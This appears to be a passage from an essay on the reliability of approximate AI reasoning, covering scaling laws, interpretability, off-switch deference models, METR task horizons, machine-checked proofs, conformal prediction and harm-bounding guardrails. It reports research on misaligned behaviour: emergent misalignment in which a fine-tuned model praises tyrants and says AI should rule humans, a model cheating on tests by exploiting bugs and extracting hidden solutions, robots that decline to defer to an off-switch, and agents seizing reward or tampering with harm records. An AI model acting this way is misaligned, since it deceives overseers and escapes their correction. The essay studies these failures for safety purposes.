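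Rapaport also rejects the demand for an accurate model. Human abilities vary, and a machine only has to fall within their range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Every model leaves things out, and Rapaport suspects that a mind has to ignore most of the world to act at all. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the moon can be reached only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

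Loosemore would also reject the premise about emulation. If experiment can find mechanisms that work, nobody needs a model to predict their behaviour before building them. Language models were built this way. No one has a mathematical theory that predicts what a person will say next, but training has produced programs that converse on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith had argued that nobody could collect anywhere near enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In the second edition (2025), they keep the core argument and apply it to language models such as ChatGPT. They can still say that these systems sometimes fail in ways a person would not, but this shows that the systems are imperfect, which Rapaport never denied.

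### What trained networks add

Neural networks matter to the dispute because each side can claim part of their success, though neither was describing them. A network learns by adjusting its connection strengths to reduce an overall error. Suppose a network has a single connection of strength 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. It outputs 1 × 2 = 2, for a squared error of (2 − 6)² = 16. By calculus, this error changes with the strength at a rate of 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Subtracting 0.1 times this rate from the strength raises it to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64.

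The rule for changing each part thus follows directly from the performance the designer wants from the whole. The rules for the cells in Life are not derived from a desired overall result in this way. To that extent, Loosemore was wrong about the relationship between local rules and global behaviour. The penalty that language models learn to reduce also comes from probability theory. It is the same −log q used to train amortized predictors, and it rewards accurate probabilities, as Yudkowsky's standard would.

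But researchers can't tell from the learning rule what mechanisms the network will end up with, and they found many details of the design by trial and error. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several changes to one component of the transformer. Some improved the transformer's predictions, but he had no explanation and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". This trial and error is close to the research method that Loosemore recommended.

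The overall error is surprisingly predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the average penalty per token, N is the number of connection strengths and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula gives a penalty of 1.99 for a model with 280 billion strengths and 300 billion tokens, and 1.94 for one with 70 billion strengths and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly as much computation to train. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the second model, and it outperformed an existing model of the first kind on most tests.

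OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction made further in advance. The company's engineers accurately forecast GPT-4's final penalty from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Some individual abilities were harder to predict. On one test, for example, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

These results rule out a complete disconnect between parts and whole, but they don't support deriving a design from first principles, because researchers found the formula by training and measuring hundreds of models rather than by deriving it from the rules for the parts. The formula also predicts an average over a huge body of text, and two models with the same average may behave very differently when someone asks for dangerous advice.

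### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal features that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as their explanation predicted. However, they report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

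This kind of work also bears on Bromer's complaint about mixed-up knowledge. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to rewrite GPT-4's internal activity as combinations of 16 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can therefore recover components from the mixture, but there are far more of them than the hundred or so labels that Bromer thought people needed for numbers. When Gao and colleagues fed the rewritten activity back into GPT-4, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The rewritten version left out material that the network needs to work well, much as Loosemore feared, although better methods may recover it.

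Wu and colleagues' method for random networks uses a network's actual connection strengths to estimate its average output over random inputs, usually with less computation than running the network on many samples. The method approximately derives global behaviour from local rules, though for untrained networks.

### Guarantees of friendliness

The evidence most favourable to Loosemore concerns his last step. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. In about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, it gave malicious advice, praised tyrants or said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave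 no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

In a control experiment, the code was the same, but the user said it was for a computer security class. The resulting model almost never gave harmful answers to the other questions. The effect therefore depended on what the insecure code implied about the assistant's intentions. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

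Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later helped explain the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a feature inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the model's answers more harmful, and reducing it made them less so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Researchers were able to find and use the connection between the narrow training and the broad change, but only after the failure.

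None of this proves that guarantees are impossible. In the Game of Life, Gosper's gun provably fires a glider every 30 steps forever, because it returns to its starting state after 30 steps. But the proof assumes that the rest of the grid is empty, and a single stray glider can destroy the gun. A guarantee for a general intelligence would need similar assumptions about everything it might encounter, and nobody has yet found a property of trained networks that could support a proof as the 30-step cycle does. Loosemore ruled out only absolute guarantees, and called other indications of friendliness "a different matter".

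## How approximation errors grow when an agent acts on them

Even without an absolute guarantee, a designer can ask how reliable an approximate reasoner is. "Reliable" can mean four different things:

- Small average error: the estimates are close to the exact answers on average, over the problems the reasoner usually meets.
- Calibration: the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.
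- A worst-case bound: no estimate is wrong by more than a known amount.
- Stability: the reasoner stays accurate when conditions change.

The medical example from the discussion of approximate inference shows that a program can have some of these properties without the others. Disease B affects 1% of people. Suppose a program ignores the symptom and gives everyone a 1% probability of having B. The program is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of those people do have it. Its average error is only 1.7 percentage points, since most people lack the symptom and their exact probability is about 0.1%. But for patients with the symptom, where the answer matters, the exact probability is 33%, so the program is wrong by 32 points. If an outbreak raises the frequency of B to 10%, the program will no longer be calibrated.

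An agent relies on many estimates in a row and uses them to choose between options. Both of these can turn small errors into large ones, so none of the four properties, measured on single estimates, determines how well an agent will do when it acts.

### Errors in a chain of steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability is about 90%. To get all 100 steps right 99% of the time, the agent needs 99.99% accuracy per step.

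This calculation underestimates the success rate if the errors cluster. Suppose the agent gets every step wrong on 1% of tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of tasks without an error. The calculation also leaves out correction. If a test catches 90% of errors and the agent redoes those steps, errors remain in about 0.1% of steps, and the agent completes about 90% of tasks correctly.

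Numerical errors can partly cancel. When an agent adds up 100 estimates with independent errors of typical size 1, the total is usually off by about 10, but if every estimate is too high by 1, the total is off by 100.

A mistake can do lasting damage by putting the agent in situations it handles badly. A self-driving car that drifts towards the edge of the road sees views that were rare in its training data, so it may steer worse. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a mistake that leaves the agent off course for the rest of the task. Over 100 steps, it spends an average of 37 steps off course. If it recovered from each mistake within one step, the average would be 1. Language models run a similar risk because they read their own earlier output and can build on a mistake in it.

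### The optimizer's curse

An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to choose one whose estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth the same and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it will overestimate the chosen plan by about 2.5 on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with ten plans and 4.9 with a million. The more plans the agent compares, the more it expects from its choice, although the outcome never improves.

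The effect is smaller relative to the benefit of choosing when the plans' true values differ more. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has an estimate about 3.5 above the average. Half of this is error and half is real, so the plan turns out worse than estimated but still 1.8 better than average. If the true values vary three times as much as the errors, the real advantage is 7.1 and the error is 0.8. Errors that all the estimates share don't affect the choice.

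An agent can use Bayes' rule to correct its estimates by moving each one towards the prior average. When true values and errors vary equally, it should halve each estimate's distance from that average, and its chosen plan will then be worth what it expects, on average. But the agent must know how large its errors are. If it believes they are half their actual size, it keeps 80% of the distance instead of 50% and still overrates its chosen plan by about 1.1. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, is stricter and runs only programs that provably never overestimate their reward.

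### When a robot should defer to a human

An agent that recognizes it may be wrong can let someone else decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses when this is the agent's best choice. A robot tries to maximize a human's utility, which it has to learn from the human's preferences. It has a new plan and can carry it out at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the plan or preserves the status quo by switching the robot off. Benavoli and colleagues interpret a refusal to defer as disabling the off-switch.

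The human sometimes makes mistakes. In the main model, they compare the plan with the status quo after adding independent random noise, with standard deviation σ, to the utility of each. Suppose the robot's posterior for the plan's advantage over the status quo is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Carrying out the plan at once has an expected advantage of m. Simplifying the paper's formula, deferring has an expected advantage of

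m × Φ(m/r) + (s²/r) × φ(m/r), where r = √(s² + 2σ²)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. With m and σ both equal to 1, the robot's uncertainty determines the best action:

| Robot's uncertainty (s) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.65 |

A robot with no uncertainty expects to gain nothing from the human's judgment and to lose something from the human's mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a robot never finds it optimal to defer to a fallible human. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a fallible human, but it is not always sufficient. If the human never makes mistakes, an uncertain robot always does best by deferring, and a certain robot loses nothing by it. But if consulting the human itself reduces the robot's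 utility, a certain robot never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

Overconfidence can therefore lead a robot to act when it should defer. If the correct s is 3 but an approximation gives 1, which can happen when a variational method understates the spread, the robot acts at once and gives up 0.65 on average.

### The off-switch simulations

These results assume that the robot can reason without computational limits. To see what happens when it can't, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew the human's utility function from a Gaussian process and generated 30 noisy preferences from it with σ = 1. The robot learned from these preferences by one of four methods, which the table lists in order of increasing computation.

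| Method | What the robot computes |
|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable utility function |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution centred on that function, with a spread based on the curvature of the posterior there |
| Expectation propagation | A normal distribution fitted by matching means and covariances |
| Skew Gaussian process | The asymmetric posterior itself, with sampling to compute the answers |

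The robot that kept only the most probable function never found deferring optimal. The other three robots did defer. The skew Gaussian process came closest to the optimal decisions, but the three robots' decisions differed relatively little, which suggests that representing some uncertainty mattered more for this choice than representing it precisely.

The first result follows from the theorem, so the simulations mainly provide evidence about the other three methods. The conditions were favourable because the robot knew the distribution from which the utility functions came, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. The simulations therefore don't show that the robots would defer appropriately if their prior were wrong. Benavoli and colleagues treat the MAP method as equivalent to a neural network, but this holds only for networks that give a single prediction with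 no measure of uncertainty.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, responds to the objection that Bayesian updating is NP-hard. It argues that approximate updating, by Laplace, variational or Monte Carlo methods, is still better than ignoring uncertainty altogether. The experiment supports this for the Laplace approximation and sampling, but it didn't test a standard variational method; its fourth method was expectation propagation. It also used only 30 preferences, so it can't show that a good enough approximation will remain computationally feasible on large problems, which the hardness results call into question.

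The follow-up identifies the way people collect preferences as another source of error. Suppose one option is cheaper and another is safer, and a person can't say which is better overall. If a survey forces a choice, the person may choose differently on different days. A rational person then looks to the robot like one who makes mistakes, and a robot with no uncertainty will again refuse to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people report that they can't compare two options.

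### How language models perform on long tasks

Evidence about accumulating errors in real agents comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, compares AI agents with human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent has an estimated 50% chance of success, based on a fitted curve. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

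The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only 27 minutes. Both figures come from METR's older set of tasks. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The model therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant risk would predict.

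A likely reason is that some tasks are hard for a model whatever their length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, six attempts would all succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks. Repeated attempts would help on the tasks with mixed results but not on those GPT-5 always failed.

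In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

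The accumulation of errors still matters. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

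### What the horizons leave out

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons gives about 7 seconds at 99%. That figure is too speculative to be a measurement, but it shows that a 50% horizon of several hours is little help in judging an agent that must almost never fail.

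METR also warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. This resembles the optimizer's curse, since an automatic score only approximates what the testers want, and a model that searches for high scores can find where the approximation is wrong.

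The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, its agents' estimated success rate without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If a longer task were two of the shorter ones in a row, with independent failures, the October rate for longer tasks would be 0.46², or about 21%. The reported rate was 35%, so errors accumulated more slowly than this simple model predicts. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models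 for users.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that reliability measured on tidy tasks will carry over to untidy ones, although four months is a short period for judging a trend and the two sets of tasks differ in more than length.

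*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found continued exponential progress in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent doing work of this kind has no automatic test for whether a step has gone wrong, so it has fewer chances to correct a mistake before building on it.

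## Checks and guarantees for approximate reasoning

When an automatic test exists, it can make up for an unreliable reasoner, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a program guesses assignments for a logical formula with 400 clauses, and 1% of its guesses satisfy the formula. A checker can test each guess against every clause and reject any that fails. The program needs 100 guesses on average to find a satisfying assignment, and 459 to have a 99% chance of success, but every assignment that passes is correct.

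This guarantee covers only the answers that the checker accepts. If no guess passes, the formula may have no solution, or the program may have missed it. The checker also has to be almost perfect. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 guesses are correct, and the checker accepts all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 99 wrong answers, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. A stronger searcher can make this worse if it finds weaknesses in the checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

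Many questions have no easy check. One satisfying assignment proves that a probability is above zero, but nobody knows a short certificate for the exact probability, which depends on the number of satisfying assignments. In 1990, Carsten Lund and colleagues showed that a checker with little computing power can verify such a count by asking a much more powerful program random questions. A false claim has only a tiny chance of passing, but the powerful program still has to do the hard computation.

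### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof serves as the certificate that a statement is true. A person or an AI system can write a proof in the programming language Lean, in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step against fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms are sound, any statement whose proof it accepts is true, even if the proof came from an unreliable system.

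On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI also revised fourteen others, including by repairing proofs and correcting claims.

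Together, these make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure counts only the problems found in the first few days. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't estimate how often the model succeeds.

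Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis implies that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, even with three variables per clause. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag had assumed it in arguing that fast inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks requires low treewidth. If the disproof is correct, their argument no longer works, but exact inference would still be NP-hard, and satisfiability could still take more than polynomial time. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start to work out what it means.

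### What a proof checker cannot settle

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always produces a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement too. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Translating a claim into a formal language creates more chances for such mistakes. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a claim about ordinary subtraction into a different claim, and the kernel will check only the translated claim.

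Even when the theorem is stated correctly, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The faulty proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

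Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it proves something weaker. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. A mathematician who reuses the paper's lemma would still be relying on a claim that Lean has not checked.

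Better software won't fully solve the problem of translating mathematical prose into formal statements. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often translation succeeds on ordinary papers. People can limit the problem by reading the formal statement and its definitions themselves, since these may fill only a few pages even when the proof fills thousands.

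### Asking several times

Without a checker, a reasoner can answer a question several times and go with the majority. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the answers are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with five answers it falls to 0.9%.

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of majority voting. Suppose 5% of questions contain a trap that makes every answer wrong, and errors on the other questions are independent. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time overall, a majority of three is wrong 5.8% of the time, and no number of answers can bring the rate below 5%. Repeated answers from the same model are especially likely to share errors. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks.

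Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

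Human programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they work independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs. Multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

The same assumption matters for safety equipment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, have a combined rate of at most 1/n² if they fail independently. Two detectors that each miss one danger in a thousand would then both miss the same danger one time in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause common to both, they will both miss at least one danger in ten thousand. A designer therefore has to measure how often the detectors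 fail together, which takes far more data than measuring each one alone.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, turns the output of any predictor into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The usual version works as follows:

1. The designer sets aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training.
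2. For each case, the program calculates a score for how badly the prediction fits the true answer. One possible score is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to it.
3. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the program takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold.
4. For a new case, it lists every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the list includes the true answer. This holds even if the predictor's probabilities are inaccurate.

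The guarantee still holds when the predictor is inaccurate, but the lists get longer. In the earlier example, patients have a symptom that either disease A or disease B can cause. With the exact posterior, the 90% list contains "A only" and "B only", which is a useful diagnosis. The mean-field approximation gives "B only" a lower probability than any other state, although a third of these patients have B alone. To cover 90% of patients, the program has to set the threshold high enough to include "B only". The list then contains all four states, so the doctor learns nothing from it.

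Like calibration, the guarantee holds on average over cases. Since 97% of people have neither disease, a program that lists only "neither" for everyone meets a 95% target but is wrong about every sick person. The designer can calibrate separately for patients with the symptom, but a general agent's observations fall into far too many groups to collect 99 cases of each.

Finally, new cases have to resemble the old ones. If an outbreak raises the frequency of B from 1% to 10%, the list "neither" is correct for only 88% of people, and the program gets no warning. An agent can also cause such a shift itself, because its actions affect which cases it sees next.

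*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold during use. After each miss the program makes its lists longer, and after each success it makes them slightly shorter. The long-run miss rate then approaches the target for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent has chosen. However, the program has to learn the true answer after each prediction. Its miss rate can also be far from the target for a while after a change, and if errors are dangerous, an agent may not survive a run of them.

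### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a separate program that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a set of theories about the world, each with a posterior probability and a prediction of how likely the action is to cause harm. One of the theories is true, but which one is unknown.

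Averaging the predictions of different theories can understate a risk. If a theory with a posterior of 90% predicts a 1% chance of harm and one with a posterior of 10% predicts a 50% chance, the average is 5.9%. If the second theory is true, the real risk is more than eight times as high. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They exclude implausible theories because some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action.

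They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. For instance, suppose four theories have posteriors of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The third passes because 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%, and the fourth fails because 1% is less than 0.05 × 100%. The main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

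true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

at every step, as long as α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

In the proof, misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α. Since the posteriors add up to at most 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, so the highest prediction among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

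This result doesn't require the observations to be independent, so it can apply to an agent whose choices affect its data. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for independent observations, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This version holds only after enough data, and they don't say how much is enough.

### How cautious the guardrail is

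Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. An unknown list of ten yes-or-no values determined the levers' average rewards, so there were 1,024 equally probable theories. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the agent's aim conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

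For the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction. With high values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. In this experiment, the guardrail was useful only at settings where the theorem gave no strong guarantee.

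Even when the guardrail used the true theory, many agents exploded if it allowed a 10% risk of explosion per action. An agent that takes that risk at every step has a 93% chance of exploding within 25 steps.

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to supply one. They do consider the risk that an agent tampers with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both probably remain plausible. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

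### Whether the bound survives approximation

The theorem assumes exact posteriors, which no machine can compute for a rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest using amortized inference and list the effect of its errors as an open problem.

If the approximation never understates a theory's posterior by more than a factor of c, dividing α by c keeps the true theory among the plausible ones. The bound then still holds, although the guardrail becomes more cautious. But this kind of relative guarantee is intractable in general, and an additive guarantee isn't enough. When α is 0.00005, an error of 0.01 can easily exclude the true theory.

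Common approximation methods can make this mistake. The mean-field approximation understated the probability of "B only" by a factor of more than 300, and an MCMC run that never reaches a peak gives it a probability of zero. If that peak contains the theory that predicts harm, the guardrail will allow the action. The error may also be larger for the actions an agent proposes, because an agent trained against the guardrail may learn to find the cases it misjudges. Even with good posteriors, the program has to search for the most pessimistic plausible theory before each action, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

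### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper by Bengio and others, proposes a broader system called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions about them, stating how uncertain it is, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail for AI agents, and to help design more capable AI safely.

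A system that only makes predictions can still influence events if people act on its answers. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, may cause customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded the system for predictions that came true, it could learn to make predictions that cause themselves to come true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the world. It also suggests asking the system counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

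These measures address the system's incentives but not the accuracy of its posterior. A Scientist AI without any goals could still miss the theory that predicts harm, so its safety as a guardrail depends on the same unsolved problem as the harm bound.

### An unambitious agent that nobody can run

Designers can also prove that an idealized agent is safe and hope that a practical version will be safe too. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, take this approach with BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They want to prevent an agent from seizing control of its own reward, which could be the best strategy for an agent like AIXI if it could overpower the people who supply the reward.

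BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies, and gives it rewards. In each episode, it tries to maximize only that episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so BoMAI can't affect the outside world until it has received all of that reward. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room.

To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and it is more likely to do so when the expected information gain is higher. Otherwise, it follows the best plan under its most probable model of the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

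The proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's models. To satisfy this assumption, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computable function, which they say makes the agent "not remotely tractable". A model could also predict all past rewards correctly but imply that future rewards depend on events outside the room, which would give BoMAI a reason to influence those events. To prevent this, they penalize models that need a lot of memory. The safety result therefore also assumes that these misleading models need more memory than an accurate model of the room.

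"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" expresses the hope that BoMAI's design will carry over to practical agents, as AIXI's did to MC-AIXI-CTW. The sealed room and the door that ends the episode when opened would carry over, because they don't depend on how the agent computes. But BoMAI ignores later episodes because its formula leaves them out. A neural network trained on short episodes would have no such formula, and might acquire habits that serve longer-term aims. An approximate search through the models might also settle on a misleading one. The paper's proof would cover neither case, and even for BoMAI it covers only eventual behavior.

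### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building guarantees into working systems. A "guaranteed safe" AI has three components:

- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

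When generate-and-check is applied to actions, the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for this approach with the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also suggest that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failure, and 95% confidence would require about three million failure-free miles. The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave differently once they are used to the cars.

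The history of bridge-building supports the value of theory in AI design. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a better theory. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a bridge, can choose its own actions and may look for gaps in its specification.

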